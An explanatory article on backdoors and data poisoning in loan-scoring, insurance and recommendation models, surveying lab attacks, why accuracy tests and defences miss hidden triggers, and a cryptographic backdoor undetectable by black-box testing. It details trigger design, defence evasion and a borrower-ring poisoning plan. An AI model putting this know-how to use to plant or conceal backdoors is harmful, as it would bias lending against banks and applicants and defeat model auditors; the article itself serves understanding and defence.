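# Backdoored recommendation and credit-scoring models: how hidden triggers can bias decisions for a favoured party

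## What a backdoored decision model is and who could plant one

A backdoored decision model works as its owner expects on almost every case, but gives a decision chosen by somebody else when the input contains a particular pattern. Suppose a bank scores loan applications automatically, and somebody has altered its model to approve anyone who asks for 12,000 dollars over 36 months and gives four years as the time at their current address. Each of those answers is common, and a loan officer would see nothing odd in any of them, but no earlier applicant happened to give all three together. An applicant with a low income and a string of missed payments who gives all three gets the loan. Everyone else gets the decision that the unaltered model would have given them.

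A decision model is any trained model or rule system whose output decides, or strongly influences, which offers, products or refusals a person receives. The main examples are credit-scoring and product-ranking models, but systems that show prompts to doctors and chat assistants that give advice also count. The favoured party is the person, firm or group that gains from the hidden behaviour, and may not be the one who planted it. For example, a programmer at the bank could plant the pattern above and sell it to applicants.

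### How a model turns past records into decisions

A credit model gets its rule from old loans. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the modeller collects a sample of past accounts, each with what the lender knew at the time of the application and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. A statistical procedure then picks out the facts that best separate good accounts from bad and gives each a weight. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, gives the usual minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller has to guess whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, since nobody lent to them.

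A scorecard, the simplest kind of credit model, gives points for each answer. Ten years in the same job earns more points than one year, and a recent missed payment earns fewer still. The bank adds up the points and lends only if the total reaches a cut-off score. The points can be calculated from the records instead of being set by hand, so anyone who alters the records can change the rule the bank lends by.

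The backdoor in the opening example would be hard to hide in a scorecard. A scorecard adds up the points for each answer, so three common answers could lift a very weak applicant over the cut-off only if at least one of them earned many points by itself. That answer would also raise the scores of thousands of ordinary applicants, and the cause would be visible in the points table. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can give weight to a combination of answers while leaving each answer nearly neutral. This helps them predict defaults, but it also lets someone hide a backdoor in them.

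A recommender learns from behaviour instead of repayments. Netflix says it uses a member's viewing history and ratings, and other members with similar tastes, to estimate how likely that member is to enjoy a title. This sort of recommender gives every item a score, and its decision is the order in which the items appear. There is no fixed cut-off, but the size of the screen acts as a rough one, because few people scroll to item 300. A bad loan eventually defaults, but a bad ranking can produce evidence in its own favour, because people buy what they see and those sales go into the next round of training.

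### The definition and three measures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen pattern is present in the input. The trigger is that pattern. To put this formally, write $f$ for the honest model, $\tilde f$ for the altered one, $T(x)$ for an input $x$ after someone has put the trigger into it, and $y_t$ for the decision the attacker wants. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, a study of backdoors in models that read tables of data, ask two things of a backdoored model:

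$$\tilde f(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{for ordinary inputs } x$$

$$\tilde f(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for any input } x$$

A backdoored model must meet both conditions. A model that approves everybody meets the second, but it is simply a bad model, and the bank would soon withdraw it. The first condition keeps the behaviour hidden.

The trigger can differ from one applicant to the next. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor in which the attacker uses a secret key to change any application slightly so that it receives the opposite decision. In a recommender, the trigger may be text that a seller could append to an item's title, as in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025), or fake users or false interactions that raise the target item's score, as in *Single-Node Trigger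 Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025).

Researchers describe an attack with three numbers. Suppose the bank trains on 100,000 past loans and an attacker has altered 500 of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, is 0.5%. (Data poisoning is the general name for tampering with training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.)

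Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a model without the backdoor would judge 8,000 of 10,000 ordinary applications correctly and the backdoored one judges 7,990 correctly, so clean accuracy falls from 80% to 79.9%. The bank will not notice this drop, because it has no unaltered copy to compare with and the sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.4 percentage points.

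The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the decision the attacker wants, but papers differ on which inputs they count. Suppose 500 test applications carry the trigger, 300 from people who should get a loan and 200 from people who should not, and the backdoored model approves all 300 of the first group and 150 of the second. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) counts every triggered input, which gives 450 out of 500, or 90%. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, which gives 150 out of 200, or 75%. A model with no backdoor that made no mistakes on these applications would score 60% on the broader count and zero on the narrower one. The narrower count is more informative for loans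 because the harm comes from approving applications that the bank should have refused.

An attacker wants to poison only a small share of the training data, leave the model's accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, and have the trigger work at a high rate. Laboratory attacks on loan data have achieved all three at once.

### Backdoor, constant skew and gaming

Two other things look much like a backdoor from the outside.

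A constant skew is a hidden preference for one party that affects every decision, without a trigger. For example, an online shop might quietly add a bonus to its own brand's score in every search. The brand name is a pattern in the input, but it isn't a trigger, because a trigger is something a person can add to the same case or leave out. A backdoored credit-scoring model would approve an applicant when the trigger is present and refuse the same applicant, with the same finances, when it is absent.

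A backdoor requires someone to plant the behaviour and someone to deliver the trigger, while a constant skew requires only the planting. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, though control of the source code can replace control of the training data. A constant skew also leaves a little evidence in every decision, whereas a backdoor leaves evidence only in the few decisions that someone triggered.

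Subpopulation poisoning, which NIST describes, is one borderline case. The attacker corrupts a model's answers for everyone who matches certain features, such as all applicants from one district who do the same kind of work. Nobody inserts a trigger when the decision is made, and the group's members may not know about the attack, so it is closer to a constant bias affecting a narrow group than to a backdoor.

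Gaming can also be mistaken for a backdoor. Without tampering with the model, an outsider learns which inputs it scores well and supplies them, as when an applicant overstates their time in a job or a seller fills a product title with popular search words. In the technical version, which NIST calls evasion, someone makes small changes to an input to flip the decision. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, but a backdoor works only for people who hold a secret key. One suspicious approval will rarely show which of the two has happened. The remedies are quite different, though, because a bank with a gamed model needs a better model, while a bank with a backdoored one needs to find out who planted the backdoor.

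Almost all examples of learned triggers come from laboratories. The real cases in shops, clinics and investment firms mostly involve a constant skew or an insider who changed a model directly. These cases are evidence that people with access do bias decision models, but not that anyone has used a learned trigger to do it.

### Who is in a position to interfere

An outside supplier that trains the model can alter the records, the code, the finished weights and even the random numbers that start the training. The buyer may see little of this. According to the FDIC, vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or code, and typically provide independent validation reports instead. Dependence on outside suppliers is common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*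 (2026). Of the financial firms, 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, and 63% ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside providers, though not necessarily for lending. Critical third-party risk worried 43% of the regulators and 23% of the vendors.

A data contributor can alter only the records it supplies, but many parties contribute. US credit-reporting agencies collected data from more than 30,000 sources at the time of the Federal Reserve Board's report, and in a recommender every account holder who clicks or rates adds to the training data. Contributors often control the example but not its label. A borrower fills in the form, for instance, but the record counts as good only if the borrower repays. A ring of borrowers could still plant a backdoor by taking out small loans with the trigger values on the form and repaying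 every one. The model would then learn from the bank's accurate records that the pattern means a safe customer.

NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. The real cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that strangers sent in. A credit model that a bank retrains once a year on data from its own accounts is harder to poison.

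An employee can bias a model after everyone else has finished checking it, and can do so by changing a weight or a cut-off, without poisoning its training data. The FDIC wants controls that let only approved people alter a model's code, and warns that improper changes can be used to evade risk limits or disguise losses. Those controls still leave approved employees able to make such changes.

The owner of a platform writes the ranking formula and holds the logs, so it can favour its own products in every search and has little need for a trigger. Shoppers, rival sellers and regulators would not know it was doing this.

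A third party has the least access. They cannot change the training data or the weights, but they can plant text where a user's assistant will read it, in a web page, a document or the assistant's stored memory. NIST lists such attacks as indirect prompt injection. The model itself is unchanged, but if the planted text stays in memory, that one user may get consistently skewed advice for months.

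### Why an accuracy test misses the trigger

The FDIC describes a procedure in which a party independent of a model's design evaluates it before the bank uses it. One common check is to score a held-out part of the original sample with the new model and see whether it separates good and bad accounts correctly. This is a reasonable way to catch crude sabotage, because NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard performance figures.

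Random spot-checks do very little to expose a trigger because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, they fail to reveal wrong behaviour on rare inputs. An attacker can deliberately choose a rare trigger. Pleiter and colleagues built one from the most common value in each of three fields, then verified that no clean record contained all three. If one honest application in a million carries the trigger by chance, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including at least one. The bank would need to test about 693,000 applications for an even chance. A model that is right 80% of the time would make nearly 140,000 ordinary mistakes on them, so one odd approval would be very hard to notice.

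Testing on held-out records is even less likely to reveal the backdoor if the attacker altered the data before the bank set those records aside. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a held-out sample of 10,000 contains about 50 altered records, each with the trigger and a label that marks the loan as repaid. The backdoored model predicts repayment for these records, and the test counts up to 50 of those predictions as correct, so the backdoor slightly raises the model's measured accuracy.

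### Two ways of looking

Since accuracy on ordinary cases cannot settle the matter, an investigator has two places left to look.

Model inspection means examining a model's weights, training data or answers to test queries for a backdoor. An inspector might search for training records that cluster strangely, or try to reconstruct a pattern that flips many decisions at once. This can work before the model is used on real cases. But it requires access that a buyer may not have, and most of the methods come from image recognition and assume a trigger with a fixed pattern. NIST also cites a result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Determining whether a dishonest supplier can defeat inspection altogether takes cryptography as well as statistics.

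An outcome audit is a search for hidden favour in a deployed model's decisions and their consequences. The auditor does not need to understand the model. If applicants the model rated as safe default far more often in one group than in another, something is wrong. How much favour this comparison can reveal depends on how many decisions the favoured party received. The method is also slow. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by their chance of serious delinquency over the next 24 months, so an audit that waits for the same outcome lags the loans by two years.

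A challenger model, a second model built independently, lets an auditor check the deployed model earlier, because the auditor can compare the two models' decisions on the day they are made. The FDIC recommends this kind of benchmarking for that reason, but cautions that a disagreement does not necessarily mean the deployed model is wrong. The two models may have learned from different data.

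## Experiments that planted triggers in loan data

The most detailed experiments on loan records come from a study by Pleiter and colleagues, first posted in 2023. They took a public table of about 589,000 loans made through the US lender LendingClub, with 60 numerical fields and eight categorical ones, and trained models to sort the loans into two classes. They ran the same backdoor attacks on three tables unrelated to lending, which covered types of forest cover, particle collisions and a survey of the sky.

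Three of the models were neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer). The fourth, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. Financial firms often prefer this kind of model because it is easier to explain. The fifth, DeepFM, is a neural network originally built to predict clicks. The attacker can read and alter training records but knows nothing about the model the victim will train on them.

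### What a trigger looks like in a table

Most research on backdoors uses images, where the trigger might be a small white square in one corner. Every pixel has the same range of values, and the square forms a pattern because its pixels touch. In a loan table, incomes run into the hundreds of thousands while missed payments rarely pass ten, and the columns could be in any order. Categorical fields allow only one answer from a list. Software usually turns "rent, own or mortgage" into three columns, exactly one of which holds a 1, so a trigger that puts a 1 in two of them describes an impossible applicant. Some fields also matter so much that changing one flips the decision of a model with no backdoor, which makes it hard to distinguish a backdoor from a field's ordinary influence.

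Pleiter and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. An out-of-range trigger uses a value 10% beyond anything in the data. The model learns it easily and no honest applicant will activate it by accident, but a simple range check would catch it, so these tests mainly measure how vulnerable the models are in principle. An in-range trigger uses ordinary values in three fields at once. This is harder to learn because the model must respond only when all three values appear together.

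The attacker must also choose whether to alter the labels. One option is to write the trigger into the record of a loan that defaulted and mark the loan as repaid. The other is to write the trigger only into the records of loans that borrowers did repay, so that a reviewer who checks those outcomes against the payment history will find them all correct. However, the model is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the rest of the record already partly explains the repayment.

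### Results on the loan table

Without poisoning, the models classified 66% or 67% of the loans correctly, and Pleiter and colleagues found that poisoning barely changed this accuracy. Because the models misjudged about one loan in three anyway, a triggered approval is even less likely to stand out.

When the trigger was an out-of-range value in a single field, a poisoning rate of 3% brought the attack success rate to nearly 100% for all but one combination of model and dataset, even when the attacker picked the least effective field. Many combinations needed far less. Spreading the trigger over two or three fields helped a little at very low poisoning rates, but not above about 0.5%. In-range triggers also came close to 100% on the loan data with the three table networks. Some in-range values worked at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, while others needed up to 3%. The researchers preferred more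 common values, which are harder to spot, so they had to poison more records. In the whole loan table, 3% is nearly 18,000 loans and 0.4% is about 2,400.

Attacks that left the labels unchanged needed roughly twice the poisoning rate on the loan data. On the forest and sky tables, which have more than two classes, SAINT often failed to learn the trigger from such attacks.

XGBoost, which uses decision trees, was no safer. On the loan table, the attack reached a 100% success rate at very low poisoning rates, whether the trigger was in or out of range and whether or not the labels were altered. A lender therefore can't avoid the problem by staying with decision trees.

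DeepFM's results were less consistent. With an in-range trigger at a 3% poisoning rate, five training runs on the loan data produced success rates of 81%, 99%, 95%, 98% and 92%. Pleiter and colleagues suspect that the default settings of the software library they used caused the variation. The variation matters to a real attacker, who gets one training run, doesn't control it, and can only learn how well the attack worked by submitting applications.

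One of the near-perfect scores, on the particle-collision data, deserves some suspicion because the in-range values already made a clean model predict the attacker's class in most cases. The success rate there mostly reflects the ordinary influence of three important fields, and someone could game an unpoisoned model by supplying the same values. The contribution of the poisoned records would be better measured by the difference between the poisoned model's success rate and a clean model's rate on the same inputs.

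### Do important fields make better triggers?

An earlier experiment on LendingClub data, reported in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), had suggested that an attacker should choose fields the model barely uses. *DBA* studied federated learning, in which several organisations train one shared model without showing each other their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. The researchers split a trigger into parts and gave each dishonest participant one part to plant. In the loan test that compared fields, the dishonest participants also scaled up their changes so that averaging would not dilute them.

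The researchers then let honest training continue for 20 rounds. After that, a trigger made of unimportant fields still worked 85.72% of the time, while one made of important fields worked 0% of the time. They explain a similar result on images by saying that training on the main task keeps changing the parts of the model that task depends on, so a backdoor planted there soon fades.

Pleiter and colleagues tested all 60 numerical loan fields and got mixed results. For SAINT and FT-Transformer, less important loan fields often made better triggers, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. But on an artificial dataset, where the fields had similar distributions and differed only in importance, the more important fields worked better. On the forest and sky data, there was no clear link between a field's importance and how well it worked as a trigger. Pleiter and colleagues also point out that Xie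 and colleagues' claim rests on two data points.

The findings probably disagree partly because Xie and colleagues measured whether a backdoor survives further honest training, while Pleiter and colleagues measured whether a model learns it in a single training run. A model could learn a trigger quickly and also lose it quickly. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the unimportant fields also did better in the round of the attack itself. For a bank that retrains from scratch once a year, the single run is the closer comparison. In the single-run tests, the choice of field stopped mattering above a 3% poisoning rate, although at very low rates a bad choice could require twenty or more times as many poisoned records. A defender who checks only the influential fields, or only the unimportant ones, would be relying on a pattern that changes from one dataset to the next.

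### Triggers in categorical fields

Much of a loan application consists of categories, such as the purpose of the loan or the type of housing, and the earlier attacks put their triggers in numbers. Three of the same researchers addressed this in November 2025 with CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues first replace each category with a number that depends on how common it is. If $c$ is the number of records in a category and $c_{\max}$ is the number in the most common one, the category becomes

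$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

Suppose 50,000 applicants have a mortgage, 40,000 rent and 10,000 own their home outright. The three categories become 0, 0.2 and 0.8. (Categories of equal size get slightly different numbers, so that each can be converted back.)

Once every field is a number, the attacker can calculate a single set of shifts that, when added to any record, pushes it towards the decision they want while keeping it close to common values. They add the shifts to some of the training records, change those records' labels, round each shifted category to the nearest real one and convert the table back to its original form. The poisoned records don't all look the same, because the trigger shifts each record's existing values instead of replacing them with fixed ones.

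None of the five main datasets contains loan decisions. The closest cover income prediction from census data, responses to a bank's marketing campaign, and card fraud. On the census data, at a 2% poisoning rate, CatBack succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model. The in-range trigger from the 2023 study succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time. That trigger had come close to 100% on loans, so the loan result does not automatically carry over to other tables about people's finances. A much cruder trigger, made of random valid values, succeeded 53% to nearly 100% of the time on the same census data, so CatBack's lead over the best simple alternative is smaller than its lead over the earlier study's trigger.

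CatBack may overstate how well its backdoor works, because the attacker calculates the shifts by making an unpoisoned model change its answer. Some of the shifted records would presumably fool a clean model too, and those successes are due to gaming rather than the backdoor.

The researchers then uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service, which automatically cleans the data and chooses and trains a model. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time across the five datasets. Accuracy on clean records changed by less than two percentage points and rose slightly for three of the datasets. The service gave no warning. It probably could not have recognised the false labels, because it had only the uploaded table and no independent record of the truth. A lender would have to check the labels itself, against its payment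 ledger.

In most of these tests the attacker had seen all the training data. When Tajalli and colleagues let the attacker see only a tenth of it, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on the three large datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on the marketing data, the smallest of the five.

### Insurance claims

Some financial models are harder to backdoor. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict how much a health insurance customer will claim and models that flag fraudulent car insurance claims. Four of the six authors worked at the German insurer Debeka. For each task, they trained a neural network and a set of decision trees, then added invented records that shared a particular pattern.

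The claim predictor was very vulnerable. Adding a single invented customer with a low claim to its 11,123 training records roughly halved its prediction for an identical customer. The model might simply have memorised that record, so the researchers also tested 20 variants that shared the pattern but differed in most other respects. The typical prediction for these also fell after only a few additions. The models' overall error didn't noticeably change.

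The attack on the fraud detector mostly failed. It usually took more than 200 identical invented records, in a training set of 12,335, before the model classified even that exact record as honest. When the researchers varied the records to make them look less suspicious, the attack failed almost completely, even with 1,000 of them. The one pattern that worked fairly well included a car make that appears only three times in the training data.

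Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had fewer fields, and some influential ones had rare values that a model could easily tie to a new outcome. The fraud detector was also strongly biased towards flagging claims, including more than 600 of 1,450 honest ones in its test, so an attacker had to change its output more. Model complexity played some part. Simplifying the tree model for health claims made it more resistant to the attack, while making the one for fraud much more complex made it far less resistant. Changing the size of the neural networks made little difference.

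The patterns in this study consisted of facts such as a customer's city or illness. Lying about these on an insurance form can void the contract, so in practice the backdoor would serve only people who already fit the pattern. This is close to subpopulation poisoning, and the researchers say the border between the two is unclear. Loan applications have the same problem, since one of the trigger fields in the LendingClub experiments was the loan's sub-grade, which the lender assigns.

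### Card transactions

Customers have much more control over what they buy. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) worked with models that read a bank client's purchases in order, each recorded as a code for the type of merchant. The trigger was one or more extra purchases, usually at the end of the history, which almost any client could make without lying.

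The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups the client belonged to, and whether the client was married. None of the three datasets concerned credit. The clean models performed poorly, scoring between 55% and 64% on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training histories, a far larger share than in the loan experiments, to make the model give the opposite of the true answer.

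The best-hidden version started from a finished clean model and changed only the internal numbers that represent two rare merchant types. The model is unchanged for clients who never shop at either, and its accuracy on clean histories was identical to three decimal places. The trigger worked 82% to 86% of the time on the marital-status data. On the other two datasets it worked 41% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Those lower rates are poor because a clean model that ignored the trigger would give the "wrong" answer about 35% to 45% of the time.

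A second design did much better, with success rates between 95% and nearly 100%. It contained a separate trigger detector that switched the model between an honest output and a dishonest one. Only someone who controls the model's design could build this, and a reviewer able to read the design would have a good chance of spotting it.

Ermilova and colleagues also considered that a bank might compare two models' answers on the same clients before replacing one with the other. The model with the detector agreed with a clean model on 71% to 89% of clients, and a more ordinary poisoned model did so on 62% to 87%. Two clean models trained separately will also disagree on some clients, and a bank would need to know how often before it could treat 81% agreement as a warning.

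### Models that read the records at the moment of decision

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are a newer kind of model that learns in advance from many tables. A bank would give the model a few thousand of its own labelled records with each new case, and the model would predict from those without a separate training run. Anyone who can write to those records can therefore poison them after the model is trained and influence the next decision.

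Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, put 10 poisoned rows among 2,000, a rate of 0.5%. The trigger worked about 96% of the time on TabPFN and 99.7% on TabICL. However, the data recorded network traffic, and the trigger was a deliberately extreme value that a range check should catch. The result is therefore better evidence of how readily these models learn a pattern than of how well the attack would work against a lender.

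Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a simpler attack without a trigger. The attacker knows one case in advance and adds an exact copy of it, with the wrong label, to the records. Across 30 datasets, one such copy reversed 53% of correct predictions by TabICL and 65% by TabPFN, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Alparslan also trained older kinds of model on the same poisoned records. The attack almost always reversed the predictions of a random forest, another collection of decision trees, but hardly ever those of logistic regression, the method behind many traditional scorecards.

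With a foundation model, the attacker can delete the false record as soon as the decision is out, so an investigator who opens the database later will find nothing wrong. Alparslan therefore wants lenders and other users to control who can write to the records, log which records each prediction used, and check those records when the prediction is made. A search for duplicates of the new case would catch this particular attack.

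### What the defences caught

The defence that did best in the 2023 study, called spectral signatures, looks for poisoned training records. The defender passes every training record through the finished model and notes the activity of one of its last layers, which for TabNet means 64 numbers per record. The defender then finds the direction in which those numbers vary most and scores each record by its position along that direction. The model relies on the trigger to classify the poisoned records, so their scores tend to bunch together at one end. Pleiter and colleagues found that the method separated poisoned loans from clean ones quite clearly. It failed for the in-range trigger on the particle-collision data, where the poisoned records didn't make the model behave very differently.

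Spectral signatures did worse against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues gave the defence the true poisoning rate, which no bank would know, and it still failed in more than three quarters of cases. General tools for finding odd records did no better. One of them, Isolation Forest, flagged 520 census records as suspicious, but none were among the 520 poisoned records in the table.

Fine-pruning works on the model instead of the data. The defender switches off the neurons that are least active on clean records, then retrains what is left. Pleiter and colleagues report figures for FT-Transformer on the forest-cover data with a one-field trigger:

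| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After retraining on clean records | 92.1% | 4.2% |

Pruning and retraining succeeded, but lowered accuracy by about three points. The researchers had to remove half the neurons in the layers they pruned, and they knew when to stop because they could watch the attack success rate fall. A bank doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure that rate. It would also need clean records for the retraining, 20,000 of them in this case. Against CatBack, the results ranged from complete removal on the card-fraud data with FT-Transformer to no effect on the marketing data with SAINT.

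Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible decision, it calculates the smallest change that would push every input into that decision, and it flags any decision that needs a much smaller change than the others. This makes sense for a model that recognises a hundred kinds of road sign, but a loan model may have only two decisions, approve and refuse, which are too few to show that one is an outlier. Pleiter and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for two-class problems and tested a brute-force substitute, which tries the possible values of each field in turn. On the loan data, this search could mistake an important field for a trigger. With certain sub-grades, a clean model put more than 90% of loans into one class, so the search would have reported a backdoor that did not exist.

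Tajalli and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to tabular data. Every backdoored model scored below the alarm threshold of 2, and the highest score in the test, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

An attacker who knows which defence the bank uses can often get past it.

Two other results are more encouraging. When Tajalli and colleagues changed a quarter of the columns to imitate a shift in the population and then retrained the models, CatBack's success with TabNet dropped to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data. With SAINT it stayed above 90%, so routine retraining may help but can't be relied on. Identifying the false records is hard, but a bank that manages it may not have to rebuild its model from scratch. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished tree model. In a test, removing the poisoned records'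 influence cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to that of a clean model.

### Who could alter 3% of a lender's records?

For a lender that trains on 100,000 past loans, a 3% poisoning rate means 3,000 false records, which most outsiders would struggle to produce. If a ring of borrowers plants the trigger by taking out and repaying loans of 12,000 dollars each over three years at 10% interest, it pays about 1,940 dollars of interest per loan, or 5.8 million dollars in total. To recover that money, it would then need about 485 more loans that it never repays. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the interest falls to about 1 million dollars and the break-even point to 81 loans. That is less far-fetched, but the ring still needs 500 creditworthy identities and must wait for the loans to count as good and for the bank to retrain.

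It isn't clear that the plan would work even then. The ring can't alter the labels, and it can only use in-range values because the form would reject anything else. Pleiter and colleagues tested unaltered labels only with a single out-of-range field, so their results don't cover the combination an outside borrower would need, which is unaltered labels with in-range values.

Brokers and branches are better placed, since they submit many applications and may know something about how the firm handles them. Kühlem and colleagues take this route seriously for insurance, and their health-claims result suggests that one corrupt branch could be enough to backdoor some models. They also note that routine removal of duplicates would defeat an attack based on identical records, and that modellers may drop the field that carries the trigger. Overall, they consider the risk from outsiders relatively low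 for models that a company uses internally, but think an attack would be comparatively easy for insiders who can reach the data and the models.

An employee who prepares the training data could alter 3,000 records in an afternoon, including their labels. The employee only needs to change the copy that the modellers use, so the lender's payment ledger would still show which loans defaulted. Comparing that copy with the ledger takes little work and would expose every altered label without the statistical methods above. It would not expose a trigger planted only in loans that were really repaid, unless the lender also compared the other fields with the original applications.

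An outside supplier that trains the whole model can plant a backdoor most easily. If the buyer never sees the training records, it can't check them for spectral signatures or compare them with the ledger. In theory, the supplier can even plant a backdoor that no practical test of the finished model will find.

None of these studies reports a trigger in a lender's working model. Every success rate above comes from researchers' own tests on models they trained themselves, trained through Vertex AI or, with TabPFN and TabICL, took ready-made from other developers. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no lender's model has been backdoored, because an affected lender would see some defaulted loans among thousands of others and might never check whether they had three answers in common.

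## A bank that buys its loan model from a dishonest supplier

The defences in the loan experiments often failed, but a better defence might have caught the same backdoors. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues set out to prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical defence will detect. In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train its loan classifier. The model reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the model on applications it had held back, finds it accurate and starts using it.

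Snoogle then opens a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells a customer how to change a few small details on the form, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves the loan. Snoogle can calculate a different edit for each customer, whereas in most of the loan experiments a single pattern worked for every applicant, so a defender could at least search for it.

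### A hidden check

Snoogle can start with an honestly trained, accurate model and add a hidden check. If an application passes the check, the altered model gives whatever decision Snoogle wants; otherwise, it gives the original model's decision. Ordinary applications must almost never pass, yet Snoogle must be able to make any application pass with small edits.

A checksum is the simplest way to do this. Suppose the application and its attached bank statements contain 120 numbers. Snoogle divides them into 30 groups of four and secretly picks "even" or "odd" for each group. An application passes the check if the count of odd numbers in every group matches Snoogle's choice. Each group matches by chance half the time, so an ordinary application passes with a probability of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. To make an application pass, Snoogle changes one number by one in each group that doesn't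 match, which takes about 15 changes on average. One more number can control whether the model approves or refuses the application.

The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the checksum, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the model's code can find the check and Snoogle's 30 secret choices. Somebody who collects enough of the customers' cleaned applications can also work out the rule and set up a rival service. Snoogle needs a check that people can read without learning how to pass it.

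### Digital signatures

Cryptographers solved that problem decades ago. A digital signature lets anyone verify that a particular person approved a message, without being able to sign in that person's name. The signer generates two long numbers, a private signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to calculate a signature, a string of digits that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature. A phone, for example, checks the maker's signature before it installs an update. A thief who takes the phone apart will find the verification key but can't use it to sign a fake update.

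A signature scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages they chose. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

Snoogle replaces the checksum with a signature check. It treats each application as three parts: the main details $w$, one digit $y$ that states the desired decision, and a stretch of unimportant digits $\sigma$ where a signature can go. If $f$ is the honest model, the altered one is

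$$\tilde f(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ f(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $+1$ means approve and $-1$ means refuse, so a customer who wants the loan needs $y=0$. Snoogle signs the customer's details with its private key and tells the customer which digits to write.

A short proof shows that testing can't expose this backdoor. Suppose somebody without the key found an application on which the two models disagree. The models differ only on applications with a valid signature, so this person must have forged one, which the scheme makes infeasible. The argument holds even for someone with the model's full code. A bank that read the code would see the signature check and know that something was wrong, but it still couldn't produce an application that passes the check.

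The signature also protects Snoogle's business. It works only with one customer's details, so a friend with a different income and address can't use it.

The application needs room for a signature, however. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. An amount between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, written to the cent, has a million possible values and can carry about 20 bits, so the signature would take up 26 such fields. The five-field form in the example is far too short. Months of card transactions would provide plenty of room, but the bank could round every amount to the nearest hundred dollars before scoring, which would destroy anything hidden in the small digits. Snoogle would then have to use larger changes, which are harder for a customer to make without lying.

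### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing two suppliers. One runs the training procedure that the bank asked for, and the other runs a backdoored version. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can tell which supplier a model came from much better than by guessing:

$$\left|\Pr[A(f)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde f)=1]\right|\le \text{a negligible amount}$$

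"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter roughly like the length of a key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. Both definitions describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't directly establish how safe a backdoor is in a model of a particular size.

Black-box undetectability means that a tester who can only submit inputs and read the decisions can't detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even when the tester has the complete model, including every weight. A third property, non-replicability, means that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. This guarantee is relative to the honest model, so if that model was already easy to game, outsiders can still game the backdoored one.

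The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, but not white-box undetectable, so the obvious response is for the bank to insist on seeing the code. All these definitions also cover only the model, not the records created when Snoogle's customers default.

A bank might instead try to damage the backdoor by training the model a little further on its own data. This usually fails to disable the signature check, because training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's answers on the training records. None of those records contains a valid signature, so the weights inside the check stay the same while the rest of the model adapts.

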